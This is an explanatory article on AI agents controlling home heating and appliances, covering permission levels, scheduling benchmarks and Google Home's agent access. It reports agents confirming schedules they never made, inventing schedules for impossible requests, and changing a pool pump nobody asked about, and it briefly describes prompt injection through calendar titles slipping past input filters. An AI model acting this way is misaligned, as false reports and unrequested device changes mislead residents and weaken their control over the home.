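# Letting AI agents run a home's heating, appliances and energy: permissions and failure detection

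## How software controls a home, and what an agent adds

Home automation means using software to run a house's heating, lighting, appliances and energy equipment. Its simple forms are old, such as a thermostat that switches on a boiler when the room drops below 19 °C, or a timer that starts the water heater after midnight. More recently, manufacturers have added network connections to these devices, and households have linked them through a hub, which is software that passes commands to them. Hubs include Google Home, Samsung's SmartThings and Home Assistant, a free open-source program that many enthusiasts run on a small computer in the house.

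An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a sequence of actions toward a goal. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "set the bedroom thermostat to 19 °C". Agents can find and use a hub's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*. MCP is separate from Matter, a standard that lets devices of different brands work together.

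By late 2026, several consumer products let AI agents control a home. Google announced in September that outside agents could use its Home platform (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*). Amazon has its own home agent, Alexa+; Samsung has built AI into SmartThings and its appliances; and Apple is adding AI to its Home app. *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* (Shivam) surveys all of these. Home Assistant and the hub maker Homey both accept Claude and ChatGPT through MCP, though Homey described the feature as one "for the brave" when announcing it.

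A person who turns up a radiator can feel whether it gets warm, but an agent can only check the hub's records. At night, the people who might notice a mistake are usually asleep.

### One command, from the agent to the heating

Suppose a resident types "warm the bedroom by ten" and goes out. The agent could read "ten" as a time of day or a number of degrees. If the resident meant the time and the room is at 18 °C, the wrong reading gives a setpoint (the target value a controller tries to hold) of 28 °C. Home Assistant's *Climate entity* gives the default limits for a heating device as 7 and 35 °C. Limits like these block absurd values but would accept a plausible mistake such as 28 °C.

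Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn (2025) measured this translation step in *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems*. A home energy management system is software that decides when a home's appliances, charger and battery use, store or export electricity. It needs exact inputs, so they counted "OXFORD" in place of "Oxford" as an error. Their agent questioned simulated users and filled in eight settings, such as arrival time and minimum temperature. On average, it stored 88% of the settings correctly. If the errors were independent, all eight settings would be right only about 36% of the time. The 88% is out of date because the study used small models that are far less capable than today's leading systems, but even a low error rate per setting makes a mistake more likely as a plan depends on more values.

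The agent then makes the tool call. In Home Assistant the command is `climate.set_temperature`, which, according to Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature*, takes a target device, a temperature or a range, and optionally a mode such as "heat". It has no field for a deadline, so the agent has to handle "by ten" separately. It can wait and send the command at the right moment, write a timed automation into the hub, or start heating at once and waste some energy. If it waits and its session ends at nine, the hub has no record of the request. The target can also cause errors, because the same command can address a room, a floor or every device with a given label, and the hub then runs it on all the matching heating devices.

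Claude connects to the Home Assistant hub from the cloud, even when the resident uses the desktop app, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*. A broadband failure therefore cuts the agent off from the house.

The command travels from the hub to the thermostat by one of two routes. The local route stays on the home network, so the hub can manage devices even when the outside connection fails (Vuknić et al., 2025). The other route passes through the manufacturer's cloud and depends on that company's service being up. Companies have been moving towards local control. Samsung's October 2026 update lets a phone send commands straight to the SmartThings hub when both are on the same Wi-Fi, with response times about 30% shorter, according to Mynavi News' *サムスン、コネクテッドリビングプラットフォーム「SmartThings」の最新アップデートを発表* (2026). This helps a resident who is at home during an outage, but not an agent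 running in a distant data centre.

The last link is the device's own controller, which uses a temperature sensor to decide whether to heat. *Thermostat Climate Controller*, a page in the documentation for ESPHome, a widely used program for such devices, describes one example. The agent only changes the controller's target temperature. If the sensor sits in the sun and reads 22 °C, the controller will correctly leave the heating off even though the bedroom is cold. If the boiler has lost pressure, the controller will call for heat but the boiler won't supply any. In both cases the room stays cold although every message along the chain arrived correctly.

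### Reported state and physical state

Reported state is the hub's record of what a device is doing, which can differ from what the device is physically doing. An air conditioner with an infrared remote control, for instance, sends nothing back, so after a command the hub records the expected result. Home Assistant's *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) calls this "assumed state". The record will read "on" even if the unit has no power or a curtain blocks the beam. Other devices report their state only when the hub polls them, so the record lags. The best devices report their new state after each command.

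Heating needs particular care because the hub keeps several values that look alike. The mode is what the device may do ("heat"), while the action is what it is doing now ("heating" or "idle"). A thermostat in heat mode is normally idle once it has reached its setpoint. At a quarter to ten, the bedroom thermostat is in heat mode with a setpoint of 20 °C and its action is "heating", but the measured temperature is 16.4 °C and falling. An agent that checks only whether its command took effect will find that it did and miss the failure, because only the temperature over the past hour shows it.

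Hubs also record when they lack information about a device. According to Home Assistant's *State and state object*, "unavailable" means the hub cannot currently get the device's state, and "unknown" means there is no value. Each record also includes the time of the last report. However, Home Assistant's developer documentation allows some devices that the hub can switch on remotely to appear as "off" when they do not respond, so "off" may only mean that the hub got no answer.

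### Fixed automations and agents

Most home automation still follows steps that somebody wrote in advance. One of Home Assistant's examples sets the living-room thermostat to 18 °C at 22:30 every night. It will do this even during a party or with a newborn in the room, but anyone can read the steps beforehand and know what it will do.

An agent receives a goal and picks the steps. The usual method is a loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do next, makes a tool call, and observes the result before reasoning again. For the bedroom, the agent might read the temperature (16.4 °C), work out that warming usually takes an hour, set the thermostat to 20 °C at nine and read the temperature again at half past. If the temperature hadn't changed, it could message the resident. It could also switch on a plug-in electric heater through a smart socket, which would meet the goal but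 leave a fire hazard running in an empty house. The reason to use an agent is that it can improvise steps no fixed schedule would include, which also means that nobody can list its actions in advance.

There is little evidence so far that the loop improves results in homes. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave six models 250 difficult requests involving several devices and scored their commands against a correct list, with 100 as a perfect match. Most models did slightly worse in the loop than in a single attempt: GPT-5-mini fell from 86.2 to 85.3, and the much weaker Gemma-2-27B from 34.3 to 27.7. Grok improved a little, from 86.3 to 88.0. On 25 failure scenarios, including power cuts and conflicting sensor readings, every model scored between 33 and 49 with every method. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that the loop has an advantage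 in these scenarios and recommend agents for failure response, but the margins of error are between 5 and 10 points, so the differences are too small to confirm this. They chose the models partly for low cost, and stronger ones may do better.

### Which devices can do harm

The figures below are typical for household equipment; individual models vary.

| Device | Power while running | What can go wrong with nobody there |
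|---|---|---|
| Car charger | About 7 kW, often for hours | Poor wiring overheats under the long load; an early stop leaves the car without enough charge |
| Heat pump | 1–5 kW, more with a backup electric heater | A stop in freezing weather can burst pipes and endanger residents; constant restarts wear out the compressor |
| Water heater with a tank | 3–4.5 kW | Water that is too hot scalds; a lukewarm tank can breed Legionella bacteria |
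| Dishwasher | 1–2.4 kW while heating water | Leaks and, rarely, fires |

Starting any one of these is usually safe if the installation is sound, but starting them together may overload the supply. A charger at 7 kW, a heat pump at 3, a water heater at 3 and a dishwasher at 2 add up to 15 kW, while a house with a 60-amp supply at 230 volts can draw only 13.8 kW. If the overload lasts, the main fuse blows and the heating stops. The heat pump is the most dangerous to stop, because the house cools slowly and the harm comes hours after the command. The dishwasher is the one to avoid leaving on unattended, and fire services commonly advise against running one overnight or in an empty house. Ovens, hobs and portable heaters are more dangerous than anything in the table, because an object left on or near them can catch fire within minutes.

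### Electricity tariffs and demand response

The time at which a home uses electricity can affect its bill. A flat tariff charges the same price per kilowatt-hour at any hour, while a time-of-use tariff has cheaper and more expensive periods fixed in advance. A dynamic tariff follows the market price, often changing every hour or half hour, and can fall below zero on a windy night or rise steeply in a shortage. Charging a car for six hours at 7 kW uses 42 kWh, which costs £4.20 at 10p per kWh and £16.80 at 40p. In one household simulated by Michelon and colleagues, the bill was about £16 with price-aware scheduling and £31 without it for the same energy, though this is a single favourable example, not an average. Demand response means changing electricity use when a utility or grid operator asks or when prices change. Households usually join a programme in return for a payment or a lower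 bill. In some programmes the customer decides each time whether to cut back, and in others the utility sends commands directly to the thermostat or charger.

### Four levels of permission

How much damage an agent can do depends on what the household has allowed it to access. This reference uses its own working division of permissions into the four levels below, and products divide them differently.

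- Read: the agent sees data, for example the temperature of the freezer.
- Operate: it commands devices, for example by starting the dishwasher at two in the morning.
- Configure: it changes lasting settings, for example by rewriting the weekly heating schedule.
- Contract: it commits the household to agreements or payments, for example by switching to another electricity tariff.

Even read access exposes private information, since a day of electricity readings shows when the house is empty. A mistake at the operate level often lasts only until the next command, but a bad schedule keeps running after the agent disconnects. An agent can also spend money without contract permission, for example by charging the car at an expensive hour on a dynamic tariff.

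A household using Home Assistant can easily give an agent more access than it meant to. Home Assistant offers agents two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" reads and operates only the devices that the household has exposed to voice assistants. The other set reads everything, including logs and history, and can perform any action, including many that configure the system. In a new installation, the main connection offers both sets under an administrator's account, and a read-only option is off by default. Users can choose device by device what an agent may reach only with the "Device control" set, although Shivam describes Home Assistant as a whole this way.

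Claude asks before it uses one of these tools, unless the user chooses to always allow it. This works well in conversation, but nobody is awake to answer overnight, so a resident who wants the agent to work then has a strong reason to choose "always allow". Giving the agent fewer tools protects the house even when everyone is asleep. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez wrote their agent's tools by hand, kept critical devices out of the test home and issued a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time. When they asked the agent for information from the operating-system layer, it kept trying with the tools it had and failed.

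### Override, watchdog and fail-safe state

An override is a resident's ability to cancel or change an automated command, such as by turning the thermostat dial. It only works if someone is there to use it and the change stays in effect. An agent that repeatedly checks the thermostat may find it set to 22 °C instead of the 19 °C it chose, and change it back. Home Assistant's records can help prevent this because they show whether a user or an automation caused a change. But agents sign in through a user's account, so an agent's command may carry the same identifier as the resident's.

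A watchdog is an independent timer or program that raises an alarm or restores a safe setting when a controller stops responding. If it ran on the hub, it would fail whenever the hub did. A simple watchdog might sound an alarm when the bedroom sensor has sent no reading for thirty minutes. But with certain types of connection, Home Assistant does not update the time of the last report when a device sends the same value again, so a working sensor in a room at a steady temperature can appear to have failed. This kind of watchdog also won't detect a controller that responds promptly but does the wrong thing.

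The fail-safe state is the setting a device falls back to when its controller or connection fails, and the right one depends on the device. A portable heater should turn off, while central heating in January should keep running at a modest temperature, say 15 °C, under the thermostat's own control. A critical load is a device whose loss of power can cause serious harm, such as a refrigerator or a machine that supplies oxygen to a patient, so its fail-safe state has to be on.

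## Scheduling appliances: the Vienna household energy agent

To benefit from a dynamic tariff, somebody in the household has to look up the next day's prices every evening and set the timers. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025) of the Technische Universität Wien describe an agent that does this job. It takes a request such as "run everything tomorrow as cheaply as possible" and picks start times for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger.

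The Vienna agent commits the schedule itself, so its mistakes enter the plan directly. In the design by Michelon and colleagues, a conventional program did the planning.

### From a request to a schedule

The system divides the day into 96 slots of 15 minutes. The washing machine needs 2 kW for two hours, the dishwasher 1.8 kW for an hour and a half, and the car 7.4 kW for six hours. None of them may pause once it has started.

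An orchestrator agent receives the request and coordinates the work using the ReAct loop. It first fetches the next day's wholesale electricity prices for Austria from a public database run by Europe's grid operators. If the request involves the car, it then reads the user's Google Calendar and infers when the car has to be ready. In the test, the calendar listed office hours from 8:00 to 18:00 every weekday, so charging had to finish before the morning commute.

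Next, the orchestrator calls a specialist agent for each appliance. Each specialist runs on the same language model as the orchestrator but has different instructions. It sends the prices to a calculator tool, which adds up the prices over every possible run and returns the cheapest start time. The specialist reports that time with a short explanation, and the orchestrator saves it. After the last appliance, the orchestrator ends the session with a summary for the user.

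Ordinary code does most of the optimising. The washing machine specialist's instructions state that the calculator's result "IS your answer". The model has to understand the request, work out the deadline and make the right calls in the right order. The orchestrator's instructions list the steps and require it to follow them in that exact order. El Makroum and colleagues therefore largely tested whether a model can follow a checklist, although they describe the system as free of hardcoded workflows.

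Scheduling the car takes more judgement, because the cheapest charging slot may end after the deadline. In that case, the specialist's instructions are to choose the latest slot that meets the deadline, which is a flaw because an earlier slot may be cheaper. The test could not expose it, because the cheapest slot that day started at 00:15 and met the deadline.

In terms of the four levels of permission, the steps need the following:

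| Step | Permission | What the agent can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch prices | None from the household | Public data |
| Read the calendar | Read | When the residents will be out |
| Consult the specialists and the calculator | None over devices | Prices and deadlines go to the cloud company that runs the model |
| Save the schedule | Operate, if appliances are connected | When each appliance starts and stops |
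| Write the summary | None | A message to the user |

If the agent saved its schedule as a timer that repeats every day, it would also need configure permission. No step needs contract permission.

The calendar is the most sensitive item in the table. El Makroum and colleagues defend the system against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads. Their filters reject requests longer than 150 characters and look for more than 50 suspicious patterns, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. However, the filters check what the user types, and the titles of calendar events reach the model through a tool instead.

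No real appliance ran during the experiment. The orchestrator saved each schedule as a file of 96 ones and zeros, which other software could pass on to a device. El Makroum and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the workflow extended "through to device control", but they dropped that phrase from the abstract of the journal version, *Agentic AI home energy management system* (2026). The agent also has no tool for reading the appliances' state, so it cannot find out whether the car is plugged in or whether the dishwasher started on schedule.

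### One appliance, then three

El Makroum and colleagues judged the schedules by comparing them with the output of a mathematical optimiser. They formulated the task as mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the cheapest plan under exact rules when some choices are yes-or-no. The task is so small that their program tries every permitted start time, about 90 for the washing machine or the dishwasher and five for the car.

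They tested three open models, with five runs per task, all on 14 October 2025.

| Model | Washing machine alone | All three appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Cheapest slot in 5 of 5 runs | All in their cheapest slots in 5 of 5 runs |
| Qwen-3-32B | Cheapest slot in 5 of 5 runs | All scheduled in 1 of 5 runs, with the car at a costlier time than necessary |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cheapest slot in 5 of 5 runs | Never all scheduled; only the washing machine in 4 runs |

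The slides of a later talk by El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Decision-Making Agents in Energy Systems*, describe how GPT-OSS-120B failed. It fetched the prices, read the calendar to find the car's deadline, scheduled only the washing machine, and ended the session. Its instructions, in capital letters, were to call the specialists for all three appliances and not to skip any. GPT-OSS-120B has the most parameters of the three models, so small size does not explain the failure.

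In a real home, this failure would leave the resident with dirty dishes and an uncharged car in the morning. The only warning would be the agent's summary, if the resident read it and noticed that two appliances were missing. A few lines of ordinary code could catch the failure more reliably by not letting the session end until the number of saved schedules matched the number of appliances requested.

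El Makroum and colleagues also asked the agent which three-hour period of the day was the most expensive. Without specific instructions, no model used the calculator and all 15 answers were wrong. After a one-sentence hint to use it, Llama-3.3-70B always did, but its answers were still all wrong. All three models answered correctly only when the instructions also explained how to read the result. An agent that schedules appliances perfectly may therefore still give a resident a confident wrong answer to an unanticipated question.

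Llama-3.3-70B's perfect score comes from five near-identical runs with one household and one day's prices. El Makroum and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the car's deadline never conflicted with charging at the lowest price. They left out heat pumps and water heaters, which are harder to schedule because the house or tank loses heat while the heating is off.

### A worked example with a shared limit

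A more serious gap is that the benchmark finds the best time for each appliance separately and sets no limit on their combined power. For 15 October, it scheduled the car to start charging at 00:15, the washing machine to start at 02:30 and the dishwasher at 02:45. All three would run together for an hour and a half and draw 11.2 kW. In a house with a 13.8 kW supply, that leaves 2.6 kW for everything else, so an agent that matched the benchmark perfectly could still blow the main fuse if a heat pump drawing 3 kW was also running.

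A smaller example shows what a shared limit does to the calculation. Suppose electricity has these prices over six hours:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (cents per kWh) | 30 | 28 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 32 |

A dishwasher needs 1 kW for two consecutive hours and must finish by the end of hour 5. A car needs 3 kW for one hour. The house can draw at most 3.5 kW, so the two cannot run at the same time.

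Taken alone, the dishwasher is cheapest in hours 3 and 4, at 12 + 10 = 22 cents. The car is cheapest in hour 4, at 3 × 10 = 30 cents. Two specialists working separately would choose exactly these slots, and the house would draw 4 kW in hour 4. The realistic options are:

| Dishwasher | Car | Total cost | Highest load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 3 and 4 | Hour 4 | 22 + 30 = 52 cents | 4 kW, over the limit |
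| Hours 3 and 4 | Hour 5 | 22 + 42 = 64 cents | 3 kW |
| Hours 2 and 3 | Hour 4 | 40 + 30 = 70 cents | 3 kW |
| Hours 4 and 5 | Hour 3 | 24 + 36 = 60 cents | 3 kW |

The cheapest schedule that respects the limit costs 60 cents, and it runs neither load in the slot that would be cheapest for that load alone. If the agent schedules the dishwasher first and fits the car around it, the total is 64 cents. If it schedules the car first, the total is 70 cents. To find the 60-cent schedule, it has to consider both loads together, which an optimiser does automatically once someone has entered the limit.

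The forbidden schedule is also the cheapest one in the table. Anyone who ranks agents by cost alone will therefore reward those that ignore the limit. (Prices can cause a similar problem outside the house, since many homes may choose the same cheap hour, which Britain's rules for car chargers address.)

### When the cheapest schedule breaks a rule

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah et al., July 2026) tested agents on conflicts of this kind. The tests used archived half-hourly prices from Octopus Agile, a British dynamic tariff, and the same three types of appliance. A single agent did all the work, without specialists. As in Vienna, the tests involved no physical appliances.

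Jonah and colleagues first tested ordinary scheduling on 12 days, with three runs per day. They compared native function calling, in which the model returns each tool call in a fixed structure, with the Vienna agent's method of writing commands as text for a program to interpret. With native function calling, Qwen-3-32B scheduled all three appliances in every run, though it had managed this only once in five attempts in Vienna. With text commands, its success rate was 75%. Much of the failure in Vienna therefore probably came from how the models had to issue commands, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

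Text commands also produced the failure that a resident would find hardest to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only half of its runs with text commands. In 89% of its failures with a single appliance, it made no tool call but returned a fluent confirmation of the schedule, so the resident would wrongly believe that the car was going to charge overnight.

Jonah and colleagues then wrote 13 scenarios in which the cheapest schedule broke a rule, the request was impossible, or something else went wrong. In one group, a 9 kW limit prevented the car from charging while another appliance ran. The table compares the results for these scenarios with those for ordinary days. All runs used native function calling.

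| Model | Ordinary days: all appliances scheduled | Ordinary days: cheapest possible schedule | Conflict scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 36% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini had a perfect record on ordinary days but broke the power limit in every run that tested it. Of the errors here, overloading the supply most directly threatens safety. Jonah and colleagues also tried clearer instructions stating that limits take priority over cost, but these made no difference to this failure. Llama-3.3-70B, which had been perfect in Vienna, came last, and the clearer instructions made it worse on several groups of scenarios.

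Other errors would mostly reduce comfort. In some scenarios, the car could not finish charging before the deadline, so the agent should have reported this and scheduled nothing. Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B invented a schedule anyway in 7 and 6 of their 12 runs. In another scenario, there was no slack before a 06:30 deadline. Claude and Gemini both stated the deadline correctly in their explanations but started charging half an hour too late, so reading an agent's explanation is a poor way to check its schedule.

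In one debatable scenario, the user asks for overnight charging, but the calendar shows a departure at 05:30. GPT-4o-mini followed the user's instruction every time, which Jonah and colleagues counted as an error. But the calendar entry could be out of date, and the user may know that. The best response is surely to ask, so an agent that works overnight should look for such conflicts before the residents go to bed.

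The errors that only cost money were smaller on most days. The commercial models' schedules never cost more than 4.4% above the cheapest possible schedule. Qwen-3-32B's schedule once cost more than double the minimum, and its errors clustered on days with volatile or negative prices. Percentages exaggerate the loss when the cheapest schedule costs almost nothing, but these are also the days when a household has the most to gain from good scheduling.

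Over one archived week, the three commercial agents spent between £24.63 and £25.00 running the appliances. Starting every appliance immediately would have cost £72.13, and using a timer set for midnight would have cost £51.27. A rule that started each appliance in the cheapest half hour did worse than the timer, at £55.33, because it ignored the price of the rest of the run. A conventional optimiser using the same prices spent £24.62, a penny less than the best agent, and solved each day in under a second.

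The Vienna group argues for using an agent because few people can write down parameters and constraints for an optimiser, while anyone can type a request. In their slides, they add that an agent can explain its decisions and answer questions about the household's energy use. These are real advantages, but none requires the language model to choose the start times. The model could interpret the request and leave that choice to an optimiser, as in the design by Michelon and colleagues.

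Jonah and colleagues conclude that a fixed program should check every schedule before it reaches a device. This policy check, a rule that runs outside the model and allows or refuses each tool call, would compare the schedule with the deadline, the power limit, the length of each run and the list of requested appliances. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) later tested a similar design. The check blocked every invalid schedule and told the agent why, and two Qwen models then produced valid schedules in all six cases. One model's schedules still cost 18.6% more than the optimum, since a valid schedule is not necessarily the cheapest.

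This check also depends on having the right rules. If the agent reads the calendar and stores a deadline of 08:30 when the resident has to leave at 07:30, a program that uses the stored deadline will approve a schedule even if the car isn't ready in time. The power limit is safer from this kind of error because an electrician can set it once and the agent never needs to interpret it.

### Wrong devices and wrong hours

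Most of these tests measure whether an agent finds a good time for the right appliance. *Multi-Agent Home Energy Management Assistant* (Jung, 2026) also examines whether the agent changed the right devices. HEMA, the system Jung built at the University of Arizona, analyses a household's energy data, answers general questions and controls simulated devices. Jung used a second language model to play the user. In the first version of the evaluation, from February 2026, HEMA achieved the user's goal in 91.9% of 295 test conversations.

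That figure is weak evidence of how well HEMA controls a home, because 225 of the conversations were about analysis and advice. In the other 70, which involved devices, HEMA achieved the goal 97.1% of the time. But when Jung checked 35 runs that involved scheduling, only 91.4% of the schedules were correct. A simulated user who sees only the agent's message can be satisfied with a bad schedule, and a real user may not notice the problem until the energy bill arrives.

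HEMA made ordinary scheduling mistakes. It once set the water heater to start at 17:00, in the expensive period, when cheaper hours were available. In two of nine car-charging cases, it scheduled charging to stop at 14:00 or 17:00. Jung suggests this could be an attempt to avoid peak prices. It could also leave a car without enough charge for the evening.

When the user asked HEMA to prepare the heating, cooling and water heater for a holiday, it sometimes changed the pool pump as well. Jung regards this as reasonable energy saving rather than a failure. That seems too generous for an unattended home. The user had not asked for the change, nobody would be there to see the result, and a pool that gets too little circulation can turn green within two weeks. The household could prevent such changes by giving the agent access only to the devices the task requires.

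HEMA kept every setting within the limits programmed for each device, such as 60–85 °F (about 16–29 °C) for the thermostat. In a later evaluation, it was instructed to get the user's agreement before significant changes, but it confirmed only 87% of its actions. Some of the rest may have been too minor to need agreement, but letting the model judge when to ask protects the user less than a hub that blocks unconfirmed actions.

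### Schedules that fail later

Two larger benchmarks help show whether scheduling is unusually difficult for agents or these systems were just poorly designed. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. To pass a control task, an agent must leave the right devices in the right state and all the others unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the 13 models, at 85.2%. It passed 94% of simple commands in the same test but only 64% of tasks that involved setting up automations, such as turning on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects motion. No model passed more than 71% of the automation tasks in either setting tested. An agent needs configure permission to do these tasks.

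An older benchmark, HomeBench, is much larger, with about 170,000 entries, but has no automation tasks. It compares an agent's commands with a fixed list of correct ones, even though several sequences can often achieve the same result. Scores on it from 2025 are now only of historical interest.

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, offer the best explanation of why scheduling is hard. Their simulator can speed up time, so it can check the result of a scheduled command without waiting. They tested 18 models on 600 episodes. GPT-5.1, the strongest, succeeded in 86% of episodes in which the user gave an explicit command. Its success rate fell to 60% when it had to do something at a given time, such as turning off the lights in ten minutes, and to 56% when it had to coordinate two appliances, such as making the dishwasher and washing machine finish together. Each category had only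 50 episodes, so small differences mean little, but the drop appears across most of the models. Newer models would probably do better.

Feedback partly explains the difference. If an agent tries to set the speed of a fan that is switched off, it gets an error message and can switch the fan on first. In over 40% of the successful episodes with explicit commands, the agents had recovered from an error in this way. When an agent schedules a command, however, the simulator confirms that it has stored the command but does not check whether it will work, and it returns no error if the command later fails. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real smart home platforms have the same problem. Somebody may unplug the device or change its mode before the scheduled time.

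GPT-4.1 mostly failed to detect its own mistakes, even though it had access to the state of the home. When prompted to review its schedule before and after the scheduled time, it fixed at most 18.5% of its failures in tasks that depended on one appliance finishing, and none in tasks that required coordinating two appliances. When the system explicitly reported that a command had failed, it recovered in 55–67% of cases.

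A household can use a slower, more accurate model for overnight planning. Seo and colleagues regard GPT-5.1 as too slow for a home because it took around two minutes to handle a scheduling request. That delay would be irritating for a light switch, but it hardly matters for a dishwasher that will run at three in the morning.

The missing failure signal is a more practical problem and looks solvable, at least for single appliances. Detecting that one dishwasher has not started is much easier than managing a power cut, which Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested at Oregon State University. A smart socket that measures power can show whether a dishwasher is running. If the dishwasher is scheduled to start at 02:45 but is drawing no power at 03:00, a simple program on the hub can alert the agent, which could then look for another cheap slot before breakfast. For the car, the program should wake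 the resident if too little time remains to charge it before the morning commute.

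## Permissions on a commercial platform: Google Home and outside agents

The scheduling agents above controlled only simulated appliances. Home MCP, which Google opened to early access on 16 September 2026, lets outside agents control real ones. Any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol can connect through it, and Google names Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity as examples. For now, Home MCP is available only in the United States, in English, to subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced. The subscription costs $20 a month or $200 a year, according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*.

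### Connecting an agent

Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, describes a setup that suits software developers better than most households. The user creates a project in Google Cloud, the company's service for developers, and switches on the Home API, which lets other software communicate with Google Home. The user then configures the consent screen where somebody will later approve the agent's access. Finally, the user creates an ID and a secret key that identify the agent's software to Google, enters the web address that will receive Google's approval, and publishes the result as an app.

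The approval uses OAuth, a standard that gives the agent a digital key instead of the user's Google password. According to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*, an agent therefore cannot connect itself without the user's explicit permission. But Google also suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. A resident who has never opened Google Cloud will probably accept the help, and may then approve a request that the agent prepared. At launch, Google's instructions for having the agent do the configuration still pointed to a test server.

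### What the agent can see and do

A connected agent can list every room and device, read each device's current state, send commands with values such as a temperature, and search the record of past events. Constantin reports that this access covers all the home's devices, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs that use the Matter standard, and their history. Google's early testers had agents count the week's loads of laundry and summarise footage from several cameras. An agent can also find video clips for a parent who wants to know how the children spent their time after coming home.

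An agent could use Google's history to find faults that a single reading would miss. If the history includes regular temperature readings, the agent could detect a heating failure like the one in the earlier bedroom example, which only the falling temperature revealed. It can also play a message through a Google Home speaker, which is more likely to wake a resident than a notification on a silenced phone. Neither feature helps if the agent has stopped, so the house still needs an independent watchdog.

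The reported powers fit the four levels of permission as follows:

| Permission | What the agent can do | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See rooms, devices, current states, past events and camera clips | Data on familiar faces reportedly needs separate approval |
| Operate | Command lights, thermostats and other compatible devices; speak through speakers | It cannot unlock doors, and Google limits the rate of requests |
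| Configure | Reportedly nothing that creates an automation | A changed thermostat setting may still last for days |
| Contract | No reported power to buy anything or switch supplier | The agent may have this power through other accounts |

The last row matters because an agent can connect to many services at once. An agent that can also use the household's email and log in to the electricity supplier's website may be able to change the tariff without going through Google Home. Google's consent screen covers only the access granted through Google.

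### Google's limits and its warning

Every account of the launch says that agents cannot unlock doors. Only Tom's Guide reports that they also cannot open garage doors or disarm alarms, so a household should test those two restrictions before relying on them. Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa* reports a limit on requests, which could slow down an agent that keeps switching a heat pump on and off but would not stop a single wrong command.

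The details about faces and automations are also less certain. According to the newsletter *Agents At The Door*, an agent needs separate authorisation from a household manager to see which familiar faces a Nest camera has recognised, and at least one compatible camera must already have the feature switched on. It also reports that agents cannot yet create automations through Home MCP and that Google is reserving this for a future update. Xataka, however, says an agent with access to the home's history could create automations.

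If the newsletter is right, the restriction stops an agent from leaving faulty rules behind in Google Home after it disconnects, but an agent that runs on its own timer could still turn down the heating every night at eleven. This schedule would be stored in the agent's account, where the rest of the household could not see it, whereas an automation in Google Home would be visible in the app.

Google warns in its developer documentation that, depending on the agent, "connecting it to Home MCP can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". Digital Trends attributes the same warning to Taylor Lehman, the product manager who announced Home MCP, and says Lehman advises users to read the developer policies and terms of service first. The warning is too general to help a household decide what to connect, because "undesired behaviour" covers both a lamp that comes on at the wrong time and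 a boiler that stays off in January.

### What a single approval covers

Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* explains how households give ordinary outside apps access to their devices. These rules predate Home MCP and do not mention it, but they probably apply, since Home MCP also uses the Home API and a Google consent screen. However, reports that agents can reach every device leave some doubt about how much choice the user gets. Google also has policies for any developer who integrates with its home platform. A resident who sets up a cloud project to connect an agent appears to count as a developer, and so may have to follow these policies too.

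Under the rules for apps, a resident who taps "Allow" gives the app access to all devices of the types it has requested. The resident can first open a settings menu and switch off whole types, such as lights. The resident can choose individual devices only for types that Google classes as sensitive, such as locks.

The approval also covers devices the household does not own yet. If a type is switched on, the app automatically gets access to new devices of that type. For sensitive types, this happens only if the resident has allowed every existing device of that type.

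Suppose a household connects an agent in October and lets it control the smart plugs, which then power only lamps. In December, a grandfather moves in with a CPAP machine, which blows air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. The family connects it to a new smart plug so they can tell from its power use whether he is wearing the mask. Unless Google treats plugs as sensitive, the October approval also lets the agent switch off the CPAP machine without anyone tapping "Allow" again.

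The grandfather may not know that the agent exists. The rules describe approval by the person who links the app, but no step where the other residents agree. Home managers, who control the home's settings, can see and remove apps that other managers have linked, but they have to check for them. Children, lodgers and guests have even less say, although they appear in the camera clips and depend on the same heating. The reported extra approval for face data doesn't solve this, because a manager gives it on behalf of the person whose face the camera recognises.

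A household could agree on limits before connecting an agent, such as which rooms it may control and the lowest temperature it may set at night. Everyone who sleeps in the house should also know how to turn the heating back up by hand and how to stop the agent from reversing the change.

The rules set no end date for access, so it continues until somebody removes it. Google's sign-in system normally cuts off an app in test mode after seven days, but the Home MCP setup requires publishing the app, which removes this limit. An agent connected for a two-week holiday could therefore still have access the following winter.

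Removing access can also go wrong in two ways:

- A resident can unlink an app either in the Google Home app or on the Google account page. The account page removes only that resident's own link, so an app that another member has also connected keeps its access to the home.
- Ordinary apps can create automations, and Google warns that these will no longer run as expected after somebody removes the app. If one of them turned the heating up at five every morning, the house could stay cold with no obvious cause.

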